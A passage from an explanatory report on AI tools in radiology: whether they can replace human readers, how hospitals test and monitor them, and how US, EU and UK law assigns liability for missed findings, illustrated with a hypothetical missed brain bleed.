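Staff shortages are a stronger argument than savings for removing the human reading. Nash and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If a patient's X-ray would otherwise wait five weeks, a same-day AI result could be safer even if a radiologist would be slightly more accurate.

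Human readers also miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with double reading.

Clinicians can also make results worse by overruling the AI. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had labelled "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole group. Removing the readers would have spared nearly 1,900 women an unnecessary recall, but 20 women with cancer would have received a normal result.

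The radiologists also rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. Some of those alerts may have been for real cancers, but only follow-up can show how many.

Rare findings are a strong reason to keep a human reader. A condition that appears in one scan in 50,000 would turn up about once in each arm of the MASAI trial. Even a trial that large cannot show whether the AI recognises the condition, and the developer may have had few examples for training. A radiologist might recognise it from having seen it in a textbook, or at least see that something is wrong.

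Changes in the images are harder to notice without a reader. Staff would soon notice an upward drift in the AI's scores, like the one Kelly and colleagues found in London, because the clinics would fill up. They could more easily miss a downward drift, which would make the clinics quieter while the AI cleared more women with cancer.

Differences between machines were already a concern in 2020, when two US radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). PRAIM partly addresses this concern for breast screening because it included machines from five manufacturers.

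Nash and colleagues warn that removing normal scans would leave radiologists with a worklist of only difficult cases, which could tire them, and that trainees need to see many normal X-rays to recognise an abnormal one. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible for a missed finding. Patients may object too. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

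### What evidence would justify removal

A hospital should first compare AI with the care its patients would otherwise get. An AI tool that performs worse than two specialists may still improve care at a clinic where nobody can read the scans.

The next step is a study in which radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's answer, and researchers follow the patients long enough to discover what both missed. In breast screening, follow-up should last at least until the next screening round. If the results are good, a randomised trial can let the AI clear scans without a human reading. The trial should count serious misses separately and set a limit on them in advance.

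Such a trial has to be large because serious misses are rare. If *n* cleared scans contain no serious miss, the highest true miss rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To rule out a rate above one serious miss per 10,000 cleared scans, researchers would need about 30,000 cleared scans with reliable follow-up and no serious misses. If there were one serious miss, they would need about 47,000.

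The trial should also record who catches input errors once a radiologist no longer reads every image. In retinal screening, the operator is beside the patient and can repeat a bad photograph. A service that clears chest X-rays overnight would need someone with similar authority to check the patient's identity and the image, and a radiologist to take over when the software rejects an X-ray.

Approval for one use should not extend automatically to another. A result applies to a particular task, threshold and software version, and the software used in PRAIM was updated ten times in less than two years. A hospital that changes any of these at least has to check that the old results still hold, and may need new evidence.

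Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the AI at a breast screening service clears 100,000 scans a year and radiologists re-read 5% of them. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer in 5,800, they would expect to find about one missed cancer a year. The miss rate could double without anyone noticing, so the service would also need faster warning signs, such as a sudden change in the share of scans that the AI clears.

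## How can a hospital show that its checks work?

A hospital needs assurance, which is evidence that the tool, the routing rules, the display and the reviewers work together on its own patients. Evidence about the tool alone isn't enough. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), UK guidance by the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a hypothetical case in which a child with bleeding inside the skull has a head CT at a busy hospital. The triage tool is only for adults, so it doesn't move the scan up the queue. The radiographer notices the bleed but tells nobody, assuming the tool will flag it. The radiologist reaches the scan several hours later.

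The problem in this example arose because children and adults shared one reading list and staff didn't know the tool's age limit. No component broke down, and a test of the tool's accuracy in adults would have found nothing wrong. The department kept the tool and changed its system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list.

Hospitals can collect this evidence before and after a tool enters care. In local acceptance testing, a hospital tests the tool on its own images against criteria set in advance. In post-deployment monitoring, the hospital continues to measure the tool, its inputs and its use.

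### Testing before the tool affects care

Before anyone runs the tool, the hospital should write down what would count as a pass, or staff may be tempted to accept whatever result they get. The measure matters too. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes AI tools that went into full use after more than 90% agreement in a three-month pilot. But if 5% of head CTs contain bleeding, a tool that never flagged anything would still agree with a perfect radiologist on 95% of the scans. It would fail a test that set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

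The hospital next tests the tool's accuracy on old scans whose answers it knows. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, advises using images that the developer did not use and that reflect the hospital's own protocols and patients. If the tool falls short, the hospital may be able to adjust the tool's threshold, which *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends when needed. It should then repeat the test on fresh scans, because a threshold fitted to the first set will look better on that set than it really is.

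Staff can test the routing rules and input checks by sending unsuitable studies through a copy of the system kept separate from patient care. A useful set for a bleeding-detection tool would include a chest CT labelled as a head, a head CT with contrast, a 15-year-old's scan, a study with missing slices and a blank image. It should also include a good head CT under the wrong patient's name to test whether a person notices the error, since software filters will probably pass it. A few suitable scans with an empty body-part field would show whether the rules skip scans they should send.

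Staff can also alter good images to find out which faults matter. When Soliman added noise to imitate a lower radiation dose, the lung-nodule detector's sensitivity fell only from 45.2% to about 42%, far less than with thick slices. A hospital that got similar results from a larger test could set a strict limit on slice thickness and tolerate some noise. The detector missed all ten nodules in one of the 21 scans, even in the unaltered images, which is a reason to check individual scans as well as the average.

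IT staff should then interrupt the connections, for example by disconnecting the AI server halfway through a job or cutting its link to the PACS. They should check whether the radiologist's screen shows "not processed" and whether anyone receives an alert. When the connection returns, each result should arrive once and in the right patient's study. The test system should run at normal volume for several weeks, because a short test would miss faults like the one in the liver-fat software, which appeared only after the server had run for more than a week.

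The hospital also needs to test its reviewers. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff practise overriding wrong AI results, ideally in a simulation or another setting away from patients. In the same setting, the hospital can measure how often they succeed, using the method of the automation-bias experiments. The wrong AI results should include both missed disease and false alarms. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more alert, so they probably do better than on an ordinary day.

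In the last stage before live use, called shadow mode, the tool runs on current scans but clinicians can't see its answers. The College gives an example for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The hospital compares the tool's answers with the signed reports, has experts settle the differences, and calculates the enhanced detection rate:

$$\text{EDR} = \frac{\text{cases the reports missed and the AI found}}{\text{all confirmed cases}}$$

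If the reports missed eight of 100 confirmed cases, and the AI found five of those eight, the rate would be 5%. That is the most the tool could have added, because clinicians might have dismissed some of its five correct flags.

A hospital can start using a tool on a small scale. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, introduces tools it has developed itself. A limited rollout first checks that the routing rules select the right image series and that results arrive in time. Volunteer radiologists then use the tool in their ordinary work before everyone gets it, usually at one site first. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) adds a later phase to assess the tool's value, since an accurate tool may still not be worth keeping.

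### What 300 successful tests prove

If a hospital sends 300 test results through its system and all reach the radiologist's screen, it can rule out a failure rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, using the earlier formula for serious misses. It can't rule out lower rates. The table shows the limit for other numbers of tests and what each limit would mean for a hospital with 50,000 AI results a year.

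| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Results lost per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble ordinary use. If staff send all 300 results on one quiet afternoon, the hospital learns little about busy nights or a server that has run for ten days. It is better to spread the tests over scanners, shifts and weeks. If only 30 of the 300 came from the newest scanner, the limit for that scanner would be 9.5%.

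One failure in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the hospital then repairs the fault, the earlier successes no longer count in full because the system has changed.

Estimating a tool's sensitivity takes a different calculation. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly this many cases:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a sensitivity of about 90% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is about 140 scans, all with bleeding. If 5% of head CTs contain bleeding, the hospital would need about 2,800 consecutive scans to collect them. Choosing 140 known bleeds from the archive is much quicker, but the test may then leave out the hardest cases, because nobody may have found those bleeds.

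### What the American parameter asks for

In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It covers choosing, testing and monitoring tools that analyse images or text, but not AI that works only inside a scanner, such as software that speeds up an MRI.

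The parameter recommends that only a "qualified end-user" use the AI, meaning a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and has training in the tool, including how to judge whether its output is valid. An emergency doctor who can't interpret a head CT without the AI would not qualify, even if the AI's alerts go to that doctor's phone.

| Who | Main tasks in the parameter |
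|---|---|
| Governance group, with at least one qualified end-user | Oversees the choice, testing, monitoring and retirement of tools |
| Clinical champion | Proposes a tool, but stays outside the group that judges it |
| Radiographers who work with the tool | Train to recognise and correct images that don't suit it |
| Medical physicists | May check that scans meet the developer's specifications |
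| IT staff | May ensure that images reach the tool and results return to the right record |
| Data scientists | May help to design the local test and the monitoring |
| Manufacturer | Supplies instructions and gives notice before releasing a new version |

For each tool, the hospital should record the software version, intended purpose, acceptance results, user training and monitoring data. It should also record the routing rules and which patients are included or excluded, such as whether the tool accepts children. In the hypothetical case of the child's bleed, this record would have helped only if the radiographer had known what was in it.

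The document is guidance with limited legal weight, and some items are weaker than others. Hospitals "should" keep the records, agree on acceptance criteria in advance and monitor performance, but they only "may" monitor how often users override the AI. They "should consider" whether results go straight into the patient's record or wait for review, although the document also advises against communicating or permanently storing a result until a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. Manufacturers are "encouraged" to show whether the AI has processed or rejected a study, and why it rejected one.

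That last item should be worded more strongly, because staff need to know the reason for a rejection to decide what to do next. A hospital can make giving these reasons a condition of purchase. It also has to choose its own sample sizes and pass marks, because the parameter gives none. The parameter's clause on acceptance testing covers the model's performance but doesn't mention broken connections or how reviewers respond to wrong answers.

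The UK guidance covers only the period after a tool enters care, but gives more detail on what to measure. The Royal College of Radiologists groups the measurements under people (how staff use the AI), process (whether the AI receives the right scans and returns results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate).

| | ACR-SIIM parameter | Royal College guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for monitoring | A governance group | A named person who reports to the clinical director |
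| Disagreements and overrides | Hospitals may monitor overrides | Departments should track disagreements and assess their effect on care |
| Rejected or failed studies | Manufacturers are encouraged to give reasons | Vendors should report failure rates |
| Practice with wrong AI answers | Not specified | Recommended, ideally offline |
| Limits that trigger action | Left to the hospital | Left to the department, with an example |

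In the College's example, disagreement between the AI and the reports about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases. With 100 cases in each audit, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, but with 1,000 cases in each, a rise from 30 to 80 almost certainly wouldn't be.

Hospitals should also decide in advance when to stop using a tool. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, recommends naming the events that would require reassessing or suspending a tool. The American College of Radiology (2026) mentions "stop rules" in its announcement of the parameter, but the parameter's section on monitoring does not set any.

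### The American registry

The American College of Radiology also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiology reports from the same studies. Language models extract the findings from each report, and these findings serve as a stand-in for the right answer. Hospitals can compare their agreement rates with other sites' and investigate locally the cases where the AI and the report disagree. By June 2026, 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

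The registry measures agreement between the AI and the radiologist's report, so if a radiologist accepts the AI's wrong answer, the registry counts it as a success. According to AuntMinnie, the College is working on better reference standards that draw on electronic health records. These could include later diagnoses, which would reveal some of these mistakes.

Hospitals that take part in the registry can apply for ARCH-AI, the American College of Radiology's recognition programme. The criteria in the College's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* include a documented process in which local experts assess each model on local data. Sites attest that they meet the criteria, which is weaker evidence than an outside inspection. The College is developing formal accreditation and expects its council to vote on it in spring 2027.

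### What to watch when the diagnosis comes late or never

A biopsy result can take weeks, and an interval cancer can take years to appear. Many patients with a normal result never have another test. A hospital can therefore monitor signals it can measure without knowing the true diagnosis.

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies processed | A renamed protocol or a broken connection | A wrong study replacing a right one |
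| Rejection rate | A new scanner or poorer positioning | Wrong images that look ordinary |
| Features of the images | New equipment, settings or patients | Changes that don't affect those features |
| Share of scans flagged | A change in the images, patients or software | Extra misses balanced by extra false alarms |
| Disagreement with reports | A change in the AI or in the readers | Mistakes that both make |
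| Override rate | A change in accuracy or in attention | Wrong results that nobody questions |

Simply counting how often each tool runs can reveal a serious fault. The Mayo Clinic's 17 tools together run more than 10,000 times a week, and staff receive a weekly email with the count for each tool. Cook and colleagues report that the count for one MRI tool fell to zero because someone had changed a series description, so the routing rule no longer matched the scans. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

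Other faults only become clear over a longer period. A Mayo tool outlines arteries in the head and neck. Specialists typically finished a case in 19 minutes with its outline, compared with 44 without it, but the tool kept failing. The failures looked different from one another when staff investigated them one at a time. The annual review showed that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, whose very large images and thin slices caused the problem. Some large scans ran for over an hour before failing. The clinic changed its routing rules to exclude them while it developed a new model.

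In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a system that monitors images, AI results and readers' agreement without using the true diagnoses. They ran two commercial tools on past chest X-rays from two UK hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the system.

At one trust, the system marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning. The method set its limit close to the 90th percentile of the same X-rays, so it would have marked nearly a tenth of almost any collection, and the count of 78 doesn't measure image quality. The useful information was what the marked images had in common, because radiographers can often correct poor positioning.

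To detect changes in the AI's results, the system used a cumulative sum chart. For each patient, it estimated the probability *p* that the AI would report a given finding, based on the patient's age and sex. To test whether the odds of a positive result had doubled, it added one of these amounts to a running total:

$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p} \;\text{ if the AI reports the finding}, \qquad \ln\frac{1}{1+p} \;\text{ if it does not}$$

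If *p* is 10%, each positive result adds 0.60 and each negative result subtracts 0.10. At the expected rate of one positive in ten, the total tends to fall. If the odds of a positive result double, the total tends to rise until it crosses a limit and triggers an alert. The total can reveal a small, lasting change that is hard to see in a single week's figures.

Luis and colleagues found a few such changes, including an increase in one tool's reports of a mass in the centre of the chest. Some could be false alarms, because each chart had a 5% chance of producing one. With 20 findings, and separate charts for increases and decreases in each, a hospital would expect about two false alarms across the 40 charts even if nothing had changed.

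The corresponding data for the other trust were lost because the platform kept them for only 30 days and the researchers tried to extract them after that. A hospital should keep monitoring data long enough to investigate an error discovered months later.

### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

A reviewer may override the AI rarely because it is rarely wrong, or because the reviewer doesn't look carefully. The share of results overridden is:

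$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,r$$

Here *e* is the share of AI results that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong results that reviewers catch, and *r* is the share of correct results that they reject. Suppose *r* is zero, and two hospitals each review 1,000 results.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong results that reviewers catch | 10 | 10 |
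| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong results that remain | 0 | 40 |

The override rates are identical, so the hospitals need other evidence to tell the difference. They could run the offline test with known wrong answers, or have a second radiologist read a random sample of the accepted scans without seeing the AI's result. In a sample of 300, a second radiologist who made no mistakes should find no wrong results at hospital A and about 12 at hospital B.

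A rising agreement rate is equally ambiguous. In the UK study, each reader accepted or rejected the AI's output for 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one trust but rose from about 70% to just over 80% at the other, according to the study's statistical model. Luis and colleagues suggest in their abstract that the rise is due to automation bias, but acknowledge later that they can't distinguish this from justified trust without true diagnoses.

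The readers also differed. Those at the second trust were senior trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical duties, while those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. No individual reader's agreement changed enough to trigger an alert. A hospital that sees a similar rise should re-read some of the accepted cases before it retrains or praises its staff.

Overrides are more useful when reviewers give a reason. The study's readers could choose incorrect input data, incorrect results or a result of poor quality. Repeated reports of incorrect input data would suggest a problem with the scanner or routing, while repeated reports of incorrect results on good images would suggest a problem with the model.

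### A scanner update, week by week

Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, give an example in which monitoring detects a problem without any confirmed diagnoses. It follows a triage tool's results for scans from a single scanner. Each week, the system compares them with results from when the tool entered use, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

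$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the old and new shares of results in each category *i*. The score is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the old and new results have no category in common. If a tool used to flag 10% of scans and now flags 11%, the score is about 0.0002. If it now flags 25%, the score is about 0.03. A hospital would set its limit above the scores that ordinary weekly variation produces.

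In the example, the scanner gets a software update in week 6, and the score crosses the limit in week 7. The team investigates, makes a limited rollback in week 8 and pauses the tool while correcting errors in preprocessing, the step that prepares images for the model. After a retest, the tool returns to use, and the score is back to normal in week 10. The investigation matters because the alert alone can't show whether the fault is in the model, the images or the software between them.

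The tool had kept running between the update and the pause. The hospital would need to review the scans from that period, because the score doesn't identify the patients with wrong results. It could catch such a fault sooner by having staff check the first scans after any planned update. Re-running old test scans might not reveal this kind of fault, because those images predate the change to the scanner.

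Old scans are much more useful when the AI software changes. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, an audit compared the old and new versions of a lung-nodule tool on the same scans. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

Stable results can also hide a fault. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, the tool made 45 correct flags and 48 false ones, 93 in total. If a change in the images left it with 30 correct flags and 63 false ones, the total would still be 93 and the divergence score would be zero. The hospital would not know that the tool had missed 15 more bleeds unless someone compared the flags with the reports or re-read some scans.

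### What a small hospital can afford

Thorough testing takes more time than most hospitals have. In the project with 10,000 past cases, two expert radiologists read each case to establish the correct answer, and a third settled disagreements. At two minutes per reading, the first two would need about 670 hours in total. Luis and colleagues say that the costs and staffing needs of automated monitoring still require study.

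The Royal College of Radiologists suggests a simpler audit for departments without the necessary software. Staff review every scan that the AI flagged over a set period and count how many flags were right. At the rate in the earlier example, a hospital with 200 head CTs a month would have about 19 flags to check. This audit can't find bleeds that the AI missed, so staff should also compare the AI's negative results with reports that describe bleeding. A keyword search can find many of those reports.

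Hospitals can share some of the testing. If ten hospitals use the same software version and each runs 30 independent tests of it without a failure, they can combine the results as 300 tests, provided that their scanners and patients are similar. But each hospital has its own routing rules, network and reviewers. It can count only its own 30 tests of these, which leave a possible failure rate of up to 9.5%. The College's UK register of AI tools can help departments find others that use the same product.

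In the United States, a small hospital can join Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry, instead of building its own monitoring system. The College's *Interest Form* offers the first year free to organisations that enrol in ARCH-AI. AHRA, an association for imaging managers, points out that thousands of facilities already send data to the College's other registries, so many have the necessary connections. The hospital still needs someone to investigate the disagreements.

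The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals that are short of money to put the most effort into the tools with the greatest clinical risk. A missed pneumothorax can harm a patient within hours, so a tool that detects it needs more frequent audits than a lower-risk tool. Monitoring becomes more expensive when radiologists no longer read the images because, as Nash and colleagues point out, the hospital then has no routine reports to compare with the AI's results. It has to pay radiologists to read a sample for comparison, and a small hospital should include that cost when it calculates what autonomous reading would save.

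## What does the law ask of the human reviewer, and who is liable for a missed error?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a radiologist who signs a report is generally responsible for the reading, even if an AI tool made the same error. If the error began before the scan reached the radiologist, a hospital or software company may share the liability. Liability law determines who has to compensate an injured patient, while device regulation limits what a manufacturer can sell and for what purpose.

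Most claims against clinicians are for negligence. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner, and caused an injury by doing so. A wrong report is not necessarily negligent, because careful radiologists also miss bleeds.

### What a US clearance leaves to the clinician

US federal regulations define types of AI device, and each definition implies what the clinician still has to do. Under 21 CFR 892.2080, radiological triage software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for all of them. Under 21 CFR 892.2070, software that marks possible abnormalities is not a replacement for a qualified radiologist's review. A radiologist who relied on either type to skip an unflagged scan would therefore be using it for a purpose the FDA never authorised.

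Each product also comes with instructions for use, which include how it performed in the tests behind its clearance. The American College of Radiology advises hospitals to make these instructions easy to find. Either side can use them in court. If the instructions are to view the full images and the PACS log shows that the radiologist opened only a preview, the patient has strong evidence of carelessness.

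The instructions do not settle the case, because state law defines negligence, usually by what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. Professional guidance does not settle it either. The College warns that its parameter on imaging AI is not a legal standard of care, and cites two court cases. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an older College document as a national rule on who may perform certain X-ray procedures. In a 2003 Arizona case, however, a concurring opinion called such documents useful for determining the standard of care. A hospital that ignores the parameter may have to explain why, and the College suggests that practitioners who depart from it substantially consider recording their reasons.

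An autonomous device changes the clinician's tasks. The FDA authorised LumineticsCore, used with a specified camera, to detect diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The clinic has to select eligible patients, take adequate photographs and act on the result, but nobody there has to interpret the photographs. It would make little sense to blame a family doctor for failing to see a lesion that the device was meant to find. The American Medical Association says developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them, but its policy does not bind courts.

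If a clinic used the same device on someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, more of the responsibility would return to the clinic. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its authorised purpose, because the FDA regulates devices and leaves medical practice largely to the states. The doctor may have to justify that use, and the manufacturer can argue that it never offered the device for such patients.

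This freedom is a poor defence when a faulty routing rule sends a 20-year-old's scan to an adult tool, because nobody made a clinical decision to use it. A doctor who deliberately chose the tool could explain the clinical reason.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

Imaging AI in the EU must comply with both medical-device law and the AI Act. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announces official guidance on how the two fit together. According to *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explanation of that guidance by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, most AI devices that need certification from a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products) count as high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act does not change their class under device law.

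The Act distinguishes the provider, here the manufacturer, from the deployer, here the hospital. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes understanding the system's limits, noticing when it behaves oddly, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to disregard or stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. Article 14 therefore does not require a radiologist to read every scan, and an autonomous tool could comply through other safeguards.

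The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the legal text, which requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. A hospital that writes its own routing rules has some control over those data.

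The hospital must also monitor the tool and immediately tell the manufacturer about any serious incident. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and either the manufacturer or the distributor. It must store the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the uses listed in a separate annex of the Act from 2 December 2027.

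| Duty | Who has it | When it applies to AI in medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Manufacturer and hospital | Since 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Designing for human oversight (Article 14) | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight, input data, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Hospital | 2 August 2028 |

Older products may be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer first sells a bleeding-detection tool in the EU in 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the high-risk duties will generally not apply to it, even for a hospital that buys it in 2029, because the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their manufacturers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Many European hospitals are public, so this exception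 may cover them.

The new regulation keeps medical devices under the full AI Act, while it moves machinery to a lighter regime. Manufacturers can include the AI Act's requirements in their existing device assessment. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer may end up with fewer separate oversight duties while the hospital's duties stay the same.

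The AI Act allows fines but gives an injured patient no claim for compensation. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, so each country's own law still governs negligence by a radiologist or hospital.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Manufacturers have to meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and since June 2025 stricter rules have required them to monitor their products in use. For X-rays and CT, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 also require the employer, usually the hospital, to have procedures for evaluating each exposure and recording the result. The people who do this need suitable training.

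An English court would apply the *Bolam* test of 1957 and decide whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the radiologist did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. If many radiologists came to rely on the absence of an alert from a triage tool, that habit alone would not protect them, because the tool was not meant to rule out disease. The National Health Service usually pays for its employees' negligence, so the patient normally claims against the hospital trust.

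### One missed bleed and four possible defendants

Suppose the 74-year-old woman takes a blood-thinning drug. Her hospital scans her head without contrast, then scans it again with contrast to show the arteries, because the doctor also suspects a stroke. The AI tool is authorised only for scans without contrast. An update to the routing software has disabled the rule that excludes contrast scans, so the tool receives the contrast scan instead. Bright vessels hide a thin layer of blood, and the tool reports no bleeding.

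The radiologist has an hour left in the shift and 25 scans to read, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The correct images are on the screen and show the bleed. The radiologist sees the tool's result, scrolls quickly through the images and reports no bleeding. The emergency doctor lets the woman keep taking her drug, and the bleed grows and leaves her disabled.

| Defendant | The patient's claim | Evidence she would need | Likely defence |
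|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed | Expert readings, and the PACS log of which images the radiologist opened and for how long | The bleed was subtle, and careful radiologists would also have missed it |
| Hospital | It is responsible for its staff, and it failed to test the update or to provide enough readers | Employment terms, change records, test results, staffing figures and earlier complaints | The supplier concealed the change, or the radiologist had enough time |
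| Routing supplier | The update sent an unsuitable series | The old and new rules, release notes, the contract and the transfer log | The hospital set or approved the rule, or the error made no difference |
| Manufacturer | The tool should have rejected a contrast scan, or the warnings were inadequate | The instructions, software version, design and test records, and reports of similar errors | The hospital used the tool outside its authorisation |

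The claim against the radiologist is the most straightforward. The tool's wrong answer is a weak excuse because the correct images were available, and regulators authorised the triage tool on the assumption that someone would read them. The patient still has to show that the miss was careless. Her experts know she had a bleed, which makes it easier for them to find. A fairer test is to mix her scan with others and ask several radiologists to read them without knowing the outcome. Her case is strong if nine of ten find the bleed, but if only four do, the miss looks more like an ordinary limit of human reading.

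It is less certain that the routing error caused her injury. She has to show that, with the right series, the bleed would probably have been found. Had the tool analysed the right images and still reported nothing, the radiologist would have seen the same result and presumably made the same mistake. The chance that correct routing would have prevented the miss is therefore:

$$P = f \times a$$

Here *f* is the chance that the tool flags this bleed on the right series, and *a* is the chance that the radiologist then finds it. If the tool flags 85% of such bleeds and the radiologist accepts 90% of correct flags, *P* is about 77%, which is more likely than not. If the tool flags only half of bleeds this thin, *P* is 45% and the claim may fail, even though the supplier made the same error. Some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome, so the case could continue there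 even at 45%.

Experts can often replace *f* with direct evidence by running the same software version on the right series. If the software flags the bleed, the case against the supplier is much stronger. If it finds nothing, the routing error probably made no difference, however careless it was. The test can also help the patient's case against the manufacturer, because if the software works on the right series, she can focus on why it accepted the wrong one.

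The manufacturer would probably blame the hospital, as manufacturers often blamed users in the incident reports. That argument is weaker if the scan's metadata recorded the contrast, because a simple rule in the tool could then have rejected the series. In the United States, FDA clearance would not usually block the claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance through the 510(k) pathway did not bar patients from suing under state law over a device's design.

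Much of this evidence may disappear before anyone asks for it. In England, an adult usually has three years from learning of an injury to bring a claim, far longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs to be kept at a minimum. Without the logs, the hospital may not be able to prove which series the tool received, and the signed report would be the clearest remaining record of a mistake. A hospital should keep the routing rules, software versions and AI results for as long as a patient can sue.

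### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will make it easier to claim against the two companies. It replaces a 1985 law and, unlike that law, expressly counts software as a product, including AI and programs that run on a remote server. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A tool that the hospital installed in 2025 would normally stay under the old rules.

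The patient has to show that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Those rules could include the AI Act's requirements once they apply.

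Complex software can make even this hard to prove. If technical reasons make proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. It is then presumed, and the company can try to rebut that presumption. In the woman's case, the company could show that the tool also missed the bleed on the correct series.

The Directive does not cover the claim against the radiologist, since reading a scan is a service. A company cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist was also at fault. It can only try to recover part of the money from the radiologist or hospital afterwards, if national law allows. The hospital could also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the tool.

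The UK is not adopting the Directive in Great Britain. Its own Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without proof of carelessness, but it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product under that Act.

### How mock jurors judged a missed bleed

Few court decisions show how juries treat a radiologist who used AI, because most malpractice claims settle and the rest take years. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues therefore tested a hypothetical case in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). In the case, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and a radiologist reports no bleeding on the head CT although the AI has correctly flagged it as abnormal. The patient receives a clot-dissolving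 drug, which worsens the bleed and causes permanent brain damage.

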